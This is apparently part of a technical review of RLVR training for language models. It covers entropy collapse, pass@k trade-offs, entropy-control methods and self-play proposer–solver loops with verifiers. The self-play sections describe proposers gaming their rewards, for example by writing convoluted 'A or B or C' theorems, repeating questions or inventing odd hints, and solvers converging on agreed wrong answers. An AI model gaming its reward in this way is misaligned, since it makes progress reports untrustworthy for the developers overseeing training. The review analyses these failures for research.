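They also followed a single GRPO run. Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and took a test on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
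| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, test pass@1 rose by 15 points and pass@256 fell by less than one. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by only three more points, while pass@256 fell by more than four. Accuracy on the training problems kept climbing quickly, so a developer watching only that number would have had no reason to stop.

Yue and colleagues conclude that a trained model's abilities are limited to those of its base model. On AIME 2024, their base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not solve. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two problems.

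By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. A model of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems when the solutions came from a stronger model.

Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the added randomness evidently doesn't restore the solutions that training has made rare.

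#### Lucky guesses

One objection to pass@k at large k is that it rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. A model that writes varied nonsense could therefore appear to have broad abilities.

Guessing probably inflates some of the maths scores, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand. On GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after problems that were easy to guess were removed, the base model did so for five of six and the trained model for four of six. They also found the same crossing curves on coding problems, where guessing a program that passes all the tests is nearly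 impossible.

#### Longer training and more samples

Another reply is that these runs were too short. NVIDIA says that training for many more steps with its ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) method expanded the range of problems that models could solve. *BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL eventually plateaued too, at about 3,000 steps. Further training with 16 answers per problem moved the average maths score from 61.69 to 62.08 and then down to 62.02.

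BroRL raised the number of answers per problem to 512. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains a right one 15% of the time, but a group of 512 does more than 99% of the time. Training with the larger groups raised the coding score by 1.48 points, twice the gain from continuing with ProRL. So the plateau was specific to ProRL's setup. But these are average scores, so we can't tell from them whether the model solved problems that the base model couldn't.

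#### The evidence from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge to Yue and colleagues in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, where they argue that a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide gains. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data, with eight answers per problem, and tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable, so the total fell.

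They argue that most of the updates served no purpose if the goal is to solve more problems. If the true success rate is 1/8, then

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶

which differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model. On average across OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, two harder test sets, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

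In another run, Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. They gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, because GRPO's subtraction would have left no signal. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The updates only pushed down wrong answers that the model had tried, which presumably left more probability for others.

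This weakens the claim that RLVR can't expand the set of problems a model can solve, although it is hard to establish that a problem is "unsolvable". A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of getting no right answer in 256 attempts. The model could therefore probably already solve some of the newly solvable problems before RLVR, but only rarely.

Two other papers are easier to reconcile with Yue and colleagues' findings. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems that the base model sometimes gets right but more often gets wrong. A method that protects these problems got most of its advantage from not losing them, though the experiments covered only one model family and two maths benchmarks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed models' final output distribution rather than their internal representations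 of arithmetic errors. That result covers only one kind of internal representation, so it can't rule out new abilities elsewhere.

The papers on the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both sides find that ordinary RLVR on these small open models reduces the number of problems solved within a few hundred attempts. The evidence that RLVR can't teach a model anything new is much weaker, because the total can fall even when the model learns to solve some new problems, if it stops solving a larger number of others.

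### Controlling entropy

The standard remedy in older reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus. Cui and colleagues found it hard to tune. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy rise uncontrollably, and one in between kept entropy stable without improving accuracy. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

Asymmetric clipping changes GRPO's limits on how far a token's probability can move. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch, and it ignores a token once the reward has pushed its probability too far up or down, usually by 20% of its starting value. The upper limit mainly holds back rare tokens. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before its gradient disappears, while a token at 90% never reaches the limit because rising to 100% is an increase of only 11%.

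*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower one raises it, even when the rewards are random. The lower limit does this by stopping training from reducing token probabilities too far. Developers can therefore keep entropy up by loosening the upper limit or tightening the lower one, which prevented entropy collapse and improved pass@k in the paper's experiments. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) further distinguishes these effects by how likely a token was and whether its probability rose or fell.

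Cui and colleagues propose two methods that restrict updates on high-covariance tokens. When they began training Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance over all tokens was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, so a few tokens were responsible for much of the fall in entropy. Clip-Cov randomly picks some high-covariance tokens, about two in every 10,000 of all tokens, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance.

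They compared these methods with plain GRPO and with "clip-higher", which loosens the upper limit from 20% to 28%. Averaging the seven maths scores they report gives:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| Clip-higher | 39.8% | 46.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7% | 50.6% |
| KL-Cov | 41.1% | 51.6% |

The paper's own averages differ by up to 1.3 points and put KL-Cov slightly ahead at both sizes. On AIME 2024, KL-Cov raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 21.8% to 36.8%. Clip-higher helped early in training but later became unstable. When plain GRPO's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. The benchmark scores measure average accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish that the methods preserve rare solutions.

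Later results are less encouraging for Clip-Cov and suggest that controlling entropy may delay one kind of failure without affecting others. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% accuracy on MATH problems at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and did not recover. Its answers had grown so long that they hit the length limit and rarely included a final result. Because nearly every answer failed, most groups of answers had no score differences to learn from, and Clip-Cov had almost no tokens to act on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, recommends Clip-Cov but also describes a run in which response length collapsed despite it. A run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated.

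### Rewarding pass@k and changing the problems

If the goal is to solve more problems in several attempts, a natural idea is to train on pass@k itself. Its gradient for one problem is

∇ pass@k = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p

For a single problem, the gradient of pass@k points in the same direction as the gradient of pass@1 and differs only in size. With k = 8, the multiplier is 3.8 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time, 0.06 at 50%, and less than one in a million at 90%. Training on pass@k therefore shifts weight from easy problems to hard ones. It doesn't reward variety among right answers to a single problem, but it slows the narrowing by nearly halting updates once the model solves that problem often enough.

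Chen, Zheng and colleagues turn this into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). The true p is unknown, so BBG estimates the multiplier from the number of right answers in the group of eight. It then skips problems whose estimated value is very low. They built BBG on an existing method, W-RF, which gives less weight to right answers and so relies more on discouraging wrong ones. They also tried stopping W-RF early. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256:

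| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level on all four tests but lowered pass@1 by one or two points on three of them. The ten-point gain on AIME is only three more problems solved, since the test has 30. Stopping after five passes recovered much of the lost pass@256 with a quarter of the training, so it is the obvious thing to try first.

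Developers can also change which problems the model trains on. Chen, Zheng and colleagues used W-RF but skipped every problem for which at least six of eight answers were correct. On MinervaMath, pass@256 rose from 77.9% to 80.8%, while pass@1 fell from 38.9% to 35.0%. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 rose by 3.5 points and pass@1 fell by only 0.6.

Skipping mastered problems eventually leaves too few to train on. One way to replace them is to rewrite a solved problem so that it looks different but has the same answer. The model may solve the new version only some of the time, so its attempts get different scores and GRPO can learn from them again. The original answer key still applies as long as the rewrite preserves the answer. If the rewrite changes the answer, the reward is no longer correct.

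## Self-play in which the model writes its own problems

Rewriting solved problems still requires people to supply the originals and their answers, but self-play does not. A model, or two copies of it, acts as a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. Training updates both, so the problems can in principle get harder as the solver gets better. But the proposer can also learn to write problems that earn it a reward without teaching the solver anything.

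### The proposer–solver loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model both to write and to solve the problems, which are built from short Python programs. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results returns 12 for the input [1, 2, 3]. This program can become a deduction problem (predict the output), an abduction problem (find an input that gives 12) or an induction problem (write the program from examples of its inputs and outputs).

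Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer sees a few of its earlier problems and writes new ones, with an instruction to make them different.
2. Python runs the programs. Any that crash, use unsafe operations or give inconsistent output stay out of the training set.
3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. A reinforcement learning step updates the model on both roles.

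People don't have to write the problems or an answer key, but the interpreter still provides an external signal. The method worked better on larger models, with average gains of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter coding model also gained 15.2 points on maths, although it had trained only on code.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts two models from the same base, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver's majority vote serves as the answer key because no interpreter supplies the answers. R-Zero therefore has the weaknesses of both voting and self-play.

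### What the proposer earns

Let r be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero gives the proposer 1 − r, except that problems the solver always or never gets right earn nothing. R-Zero's reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time:

1 − 2|r − ½|

With eight attempts per problem, the two formulas give:

| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
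| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero appears to favour problems that are nearly impossible, since a single success earns the most. But a nearly impossible problem usually gets no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward over eight attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest at about p = 26%.

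R-Zero's target success rate of one half suits GRPO, under which a model learns most from problems of medium difficulty. But R-Zero measures success against the majority vote, so half the answers to a problem "solved half the time" disagree with its label. A majority answer with 50% support is probably wrong more often than one with 90%. The reward therefore pushes the Challenger towards questions with less reliable labels.

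A proposer that finds one high-reward question could submit it repeatedly, so R-Zero also penalises repetition. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes one way such a penalty can work. The method groups the questions in a batch by shared wording and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch in its group. In a batch of 100, a unique question loses 0.01, while each of 40 near-copies loses 0.4. A proposer could still avoid the penalty by asking the same thing in different words.

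The exact target difficulty may not matter much. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that putting R-Zero's difficulty reward into Absolute Zero had little effect on entropy and lowered final validation accuracy by 2%.

Chae and colleagues also compared two Absolute Zero models, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, with their base models. As with ordinary RLVR, the self-play models did better when given few attempts at each problem, and the base models did better when given many. But the base models' advantage with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play may preserve more variety than training on a fixed set of problems. Entropy still collapsed, though in the 3-billion-parameter model it stayed higher when the researchers stopped training the proposer, perhaps because only one role was then pushing the shared weights towards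 narrower outputs.

### How the loop breaks down

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, collect reports of self-play loops that peak early and then decline, R-Zero among them. Across the self-play literature, the failures take at least five forms:

- **Repetition and triviality.** The proposer keeps writing variations on one problem, or programs that simply return their input.
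- **Needless complexity.** It makes problems longer and more convoluted, which lowers the solver's success rate without teaching it anything useful.
- **Ambiguity.** It writes problems that have no single right answer.
- **Agreement on wrong answers.** When the reward is agreement, the solver learns to give the same wrong answer every time.
- **Exhaustion.** The proposer stops producing new problems of a suitable difficulty.

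G-Zero broke down in a different way. It trains models on open-ended tasks, such as writing emails, where answers can't be verified. The proposer writes a request and a hint, a second model answers with and without the hint, and DPO trains the second model to prefer the hinted answer. The proposer gets a higher reward when the hint makes the unhinted answer look less likely.

Over two rounds, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven measures rose from 42.8% to 43.9%. In the third round, the quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs because the model's answers had become too short, which left nothing to train on. Huang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the proposer had found odd hints that shifted the model's probabilities without improving its answers, and that their version of DPO made the shortening worse.

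### Seven runs with and without a data gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that the stability of self-play depends more on the data gate, the filter that controls which self-written problems enter the training set, than on the rewards. Most attempts to stabilise self-play adjust the rewards.

Qwen3-4B-Base served as both proposer and solver in training runs of up to 700 steps. The proposer wrote a Python function and an input, and the solver predicted the output. A gate admitted a problem to the training set only if the program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any problem the software could parse got in.

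The researchers also varied the rewards for the solver and the proposer. A grounded solver earned a reward for matching Python's output. An intrinsic solver's reward for each answer was the share of its 16 answers that agreed with it. Both kinds of proposer earned more when the solver failed. A grounded proposer's reward used Python's output as the right answer, while an intrinsic proposer's used the output the proposer had claimed.

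To find out whether Python was causing the trouble, they repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer. The final accuracies were:

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 71% | 61% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 63% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 67% | 60% |
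| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.7% | 18% |
| *Before training* | | | 14% | 53% |

On the Python task, every run with the gate learned and every run without it collapsed, regardless of the rewards used. The collapse also spread to two skills outside the training task, predicting inputs and writing code.

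Without the gate, intrinsic solvers failed the same way majority-vote training does. Within about 200 steps, nearly all their answers to a problem agreed and almost none were right. This happened in the toy language too, so Python's quirks can't be the whole cause.

Grounded solvers failed because the proposer wrote programs with no stable output. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time it runs, so an answer key from one run doesn't match the next. Such programs can't be written in the toy language, so no gate was needed to filter them out, and the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy there.

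The proposer's reward probably made this worse. Pu and colleagues define it as 1 − r, without Absolute Zero's exception for problems that nobody solves, so a program with an unpredictable output gives the proposer nearly the maximum reward. None of the rewards tested in the experiment could replace the gate, but one that gave zero for unsolved problems might have worked for longer.

The gains in the toy language are also less certain than the losses. The test had 150 problems, so the standard error is about four points. The fall from 53% to 18% is far larger than that, but a rise from 53% to 60% could be partly luck.

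Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability even when the solver is rewarded only for agreement. This holds for their runs but is doubtful as a general rule. The human-written competition problems in DAPO would presumably pass any sensible validity check, yet Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues both saw training with agreement rewards collapse on them. The gated runs may have ended too early to show the same decline, or a single narrow task may be less prone to collapse than a broad collection of problems.

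### Why a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse

With an intrinsic solver and no gate, a proposer that learned from Python's real outputs did more harm than one that relied on its own claims. The solver reached false agreement in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this unexpected effect the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation is that a grounded proposer concentrates on clean, well-structured programs. The solver's reward depends only on agreement among its answers, which is easier to reach on clean problems than on messy ones. Better problems therefore let the solver reach unanimous answers faster, whether or not those answers were correct.

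The rewards also explain why the proposer's access to the truth doesn't correct the solver. Suppose the solver gives the same wrong answer to a problem all 16 times. The solver earns the maximum reward because its answers agree, and the grounded proposer earns the maximum because the problem looks unsolvable, so neither has an incentive to change.

The effect needs more testing, because the evidence for it is mainly the difference in speed between two Python runs that both ended below 1%. In the toy language, the run with the grounded proposer finished at 38% and the one with the intrinsic proposer at 18%, so there the better-informed proposer was associated with the smaller loss.

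### Letting some bad problems through

Pu and colleagues next tested seven leak rates for the gate, with both roles using intrinsic rewards. At a leak rate of 5%, each program that fails the check has a 5% chance of getting through anyway.

With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy on the Python task fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% with a 20% leak, but dropped to 0.4% with a 40% leak.

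With a 40% leak, the model lost almost all of its ability on the task it was training for, but its score on a broader mix of tests was 32.9%, slightly above its starting level of 31.3%. A developer who followed only the mixed score would have concluded that training was having little effect.

The share of bad problems in the training set depends on both the leak rate and the share of proposals that are invalid. If 5% of invalid proposals leak through, they make up about 5% of the admitted problems when half of all proposals are invalid, but 31% when nine in ten are. Contamination can therefore change during training as the proposer changes. Bad problems can also lead the proposer to write more of them, so the loop may fail at error rates that would be tolerable with a fixed set of problems.

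A 5% leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start. But when the same leak was introduced after 150 steps with a strict gate, accuracy at step 450 was 42.0%, against 67.4% for the run that kept the strict gate. By step 500 it had recovered only to 48.1%, against 68.6%. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence that relaxing the gate doesn't help even a stable model. It could also mean that results vary widely between runs, and repeating both conditions with several random seeds would settle that.

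### Running out of usable problems

A strict gate prevented collapse but didn't keep the model improving. With grounded rewards for both roles, accuracy rose quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It rose more slowly until about step 440, as the solver practised on problems already in the pool, then levelled off. In the strictly gated run with intrinsic rewards, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool late in training.

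The share of admitted proposals stayed flat when the gate let in some invalid programs, at leak rates of up to 20%, which suggests that something other than the gate kept most proposals out. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer, which could no longer write enough problems at the right difficulty for the solver. They suggest planning the sequence of problems more carefully or adding outside problems from time to time.

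### Aiming the proposer at unsolved theorems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, give the proposer something specific to work towards. They collected 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language whose compiler can check a proof, and tried to get a model to prove as many as possible. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, has three roles, all of which start from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2:

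- The Conjecturer looks at an unsolved theorem and writes a simpler, related one.
- The Solver makes eight attempts at each original theorem and each new one, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs.
- The Guide judges whether the new theorem is relevant to the unsolved one and clearly stated.

The Conjecturer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and a Guide score. The difficulty score is 1 − r, but it drops to zero if the Solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The Guide score is

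relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions. A complexity of 3 or more makes the whole score zero. For example, a theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions gets 6 from the Guide. If the Solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the Conjecturer earns 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before rescaling within the batch.

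Because the scores are multiplied, an irrelevant theorem scores poorly even if its difficulty is right. The Guide isn't trained during the loop, so it can't drift towards giving high scores to whatever the Conjecturer writes. Its judgement doesn't come purely from the model, though, because the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini to follow the required format, and refined its instructions by looking for flaws in the theorems from a long trial run.

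### Two hundred rounds of theorem proving

The main experiment ran for about 200 rounds and more than six billion tokens, much longer than earlier self-play studies. To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved at least once:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

C is the number of outputs generated so far, R₀ is the starting solve rate, and B is the steepness of the curve. At C = M, the solve rate is halfway between R₀ and the limit A.

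The fitted limit for self-play was 67.1%, which the paper reports as 7% higher than the limit for the best reinforcement learning method without self-written problems. Self-play passed that method's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds. The fitted limits are extrapolations, but the observed curve for self-play was also higher throughout.

Self-play eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that plain reinforcement learning never solved. This comparison somewhat favors self-play, because it includes only theorems that the other method failed to solve and because self-play generated about twice as many outputs. A second run of plain reinforcement learning might also have solved a few of these theorems.

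After 6.3 million outputs, the small model had solved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts at each. This doesn't make it the better prover in general, because it had been training on these same theorems and its score counts every theorem it solved at any point. The result does show that a loop can keep making progress on a fixed set of hard problems for far longer than most self-play methods have.

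### What each part of the method contributed

Bailey and colleagues then removed or changed parts of the method:

| Version | Theorems solved | What happened to the self-written theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Fitted limit of 67.1% | They stayed similar in style to the originals |
| No Guide | Fitted limit of 65.5% | They became long and convoluted |
| No Guide and no unsolved theorem to work from | No better than plain reinforcement learning | Many were suitably hard but didn't help |
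| Conjecturer not trained | Better than plain reinforcement learning, worse than without the Guide | The Solver soon mastered them |

Without the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write conclusions of the form "A or B or C". The share of such theorems rose from under 10% in the original set to over 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The Solver needs to prove only one part of "A or B or C", but it first has to find a part it can prove. The theorem can therefore be difficult enough to earn a reward without containing a useful step towards the target.

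These convoluted theorems gave the Solver more training data than the full method did, yet it solved fewer of the originals. Counting valid problems of suitable difficulty is therefore not enough to tell whether a self-play loop is working well.

The Guide has a modest effect on the final result. The fitted limits differ by 1.6 points, and the fits varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted them to random halves of the data. The theorems are also cleaner in style partly because the Guide's instructions penalise conclusions with several unrelated alternatives. Still, the full method was ahead at every point in training, and the worst theorems appeared late, so the Guide may matter more in longer runs.

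Showing the Conjecturer an unsolved theorem seems to have helped more than the Guide did. With only the Guide removed, the system kept most of its gain, but with the target theorem removed as well, it did no better than plain reinforcement learning. So the loop's direction came mainly from problems that originated with people, although the model wrote the intermediate steps itself.

Self-play also depended on the Solver's entropy. In the main runs, the Solver learned only from correct proofs of theorems that it proved at most half the time. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, a close relative of GRPO, instead, entropy collapsed and the Solver proved each theorem either every time or never.

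The Conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it had almost no signal to learn from. The final solve rate was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. A method that controlled the Solver's entropy might have improved the result, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Whether the loop adds anything to learn

Liu and colleagues offer a more general account of why self-play stalls. In their view, a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the previous round's, meaning structure the current model can absorb and reuse.

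They measure this with epiplexity, a quantity from earlier work by Finzi and colleagues. Suppose someone wants to describe a dataset X as briefly as possible, by first describing a model P and then recording whatever P fails to predict. The best model minimises

|P| + E[log(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the model's description. The search covers only models within a fixed limit on size and computing time. Epiplexity is the length of the best model found. The other term is what still looks random to a learner with those limits.

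A file of identical lines has low epiplexity because a very short model describes it. Random digits also have low epiplexity, because no model predicts them and a longer description wouldn't help. Useful training data are somewhere in between, and exactly where depends on the learner, since a puzzle in which a large model can find structure may be noise to a small one.

In practice, Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity from training losses. For each piece of data, they take the model's loss when the piece is first used in training and subtract its loss on that piece after training. They then add up the differences. If four pieces have initial losses of 5, 3, 2 and 1, and all have a final loss of 1, the estimate is 4 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 7.

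This view helps to explain how a model can learn from problems it wrote itself. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A proposer can therefore pick two primes and give the solver their product, so it knows the answer to a problem the solver finds difficult. Absolute Zero's abduction problems work similarly, since running a program is usually easier than finding an input that produces a given output. The problem adds nothing that the model and the rules of arithmetic didn't already imply, but solving it can turn that implicit knowledge into a skill. If the problem is too hard, however, the answer looks random to the solver.

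Liu and colleagues ran two small experiments with the kinds of problem used in Absolute Zero. In the first, stronger proposers wrote problems with more learnable information (epiplexity), and induction problems contained much more of it than deduction or abduction problems. Larger solvers extracted more of it up to a point and then less, possibly because the largest could memorise the data. In the second, they tracked the data over repeated rounds of self-play. Epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the problems became repetitive.

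Liu and colleagues propose three remedies: improve the proposer and verifier along with the solver, let the model's size or thinking time grow, and have the loop search for outside information suited to the model's current weaknesses. The experiments don't test any of these remedies. The results are consistent with the diagnosis but don't establish that a shortage of learnable information caused the decline. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure with little validation and that some learnable information may be useless for the task.

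### Self-play with documents and simulated worlds

Some newer loops bring in outside material. In SPICE, which Liu and colleagues discuss, the proposer writes questions from a collection of documents, and the solver has to answer them without seeing the documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents, and its proposer uses feedback from the solver to write harder questions with checkable answers. But Liu and colleagues list Dr. Zero among the systems that peaked early and then declined, so access to documents doesn't guarantee lasting improvement. They argue that a fixed collection eventually becomes routine, and that the loop should choose new material as the solver changes.

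Other loops generate new situations by running programs. *Tempo-Zero* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trains models to answer questions about videos. A program simulates a scene, such as a shell game, renders it as a video and records exactly what happened and when. This record supplies the right answers, so the loop doesn't need a majority vote.

Tempo-Zero also filters questions strictly, discarding those whose answer can't be recovered from the frames the model sees and those whose answer stays the same both when the events are reversed and when they are shuffled. Between rounds, the model selects changes to the rules of the simulated worlds, which produce new kinds of events with equally reliable answers. Across twelve benchmarks of real videos, training raised the average score of each of the four base models tested.

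*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to planning problems, such as allocating limited resources at the lowest cost. The proposer writes a problem in words, along with its mathematical form and code. The solver is given only the words, and established optimisation software calculates the right answer.

The proposer gets no reward for a problem the software can't solve. Otherwise, the reward depends on whether the proposer's own code is correct and on how the problem's variables and constraints fit together. Duplicated or idle parts don't count, so the proposer can't increase its reward just by making the problem longer. In the researchers' comparison, this reward worked better than one based on the solver's success rate. It serves much the same purpose as the Guide in theorem proving, but uses a formula instead of a model's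 rating.

### Bad data or too little to learn?

Pu and colleagues see bad data as the main threat to self-play, while Liu and colleagues see a shortage of learnable information. They are largely explaining different failures. The Python loops lost an ability they already had when they ran without the gate. With it, they kept the ability but stopped improving, which fits a shortage of new things to learn.

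The theorem-proving results also suggest that a validity check isn't enough for continued progress. Self-written theorems with no target to work towards added nothing to plain reinforcement learning, even though Lean accepted only correct proofs in every version of the experiment. Ambiguous answers and false agreement therefore couldn't have caused the lack of improvement.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart with existing results because the learnable-information view can also explain why a gate would help. A program with an unpredictable output is noise to any learner, so a gate that removes it raises the share of learnable data. Tempo-Zero and the planning system don't distinguish the accounts either, since both combine strict checks with a growing supply of new problems.

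A direct test would train the same model with and without the gate, and with and without a steady supply of outside problems, using the same amount of computation for all four versions. If bad data is the main constraint, outside problems should barely improve the ungated loop as long as the model's own invalid problems keep entering the training data. If the gated loop has plateaued because the model has nothing left to learn from the problems it writes, outside problems should raise performance above the plateau, but more self-written problems of the same kind should not.

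Another test would check whether epiplexity predicts anything that validity and difficulty don't. Researchers could assemble two sets of valid problems with the same average solve rate but different epiplexity, and train a copy of the model on each. They would need to measure epiplexity before training, because otherwise they could explain any failed loop afterwards by saying its data contained too little to learn. The convoluted "A or B or C" theorems would be a particularly good test case, because they may contain plenty of structure to learn but helped the Solver less than simpler theorems did. If their epiplexity were high, a loop would need a measure of relevance as well.

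## What an imperfect outside verifier can and cannot prevent

Lean and the Python interpreter rarely accept anything false, so the self-play loops that used them could mostly rely on their results. Other outside verifiers make more mistakes. A loop can still work despite a surprising number of random mistakes, but a few consistent ones can make it fail.

### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right. An outside verifier accepts 90% of right answers (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 30% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate, or FPR). These rates stay the same whatever the answers look like. As with random mistakes in self-checking, each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by TPR/FPR. Here the ratio is 3, so accuracy rises from 40% to 67% after one round and 86% after two. A stricter verifier that accepts 30% of right answers and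 10% of wrong ones would raise accuracy by the same amount, but the model would have to write three times as many answers to fill the first training set.

A second verifier might accept only 20% of the model's other wrong answers but always accept one particular wrong answer, which the model gives 5% of the time. Its overall false-positive rate starts at 27%, so it looks slightly better than the first verifier.

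| Round | Accuracy, random mistakes | Accuracy, one repeated mistake | Share of answers with that mistake | FPR of the second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 67% | 69% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 13% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% | 14% | 94% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 74% | 26% | almost 100% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 25% | 75% | almost 100% |

The second verifier gives higher accuracy in the first round. But it always accepts one particular wrong answer and accepts right answers only 90% of the time, so that wrong answer becomes more common relative to right answers in every round. Accuracy peaks in round three, when the false-positive rate overtakes the true-positive rate. If the verifier also accepted every right answer, the ratio of right answers to that wrong answer would stay constant and accuracy would level off at 89%.

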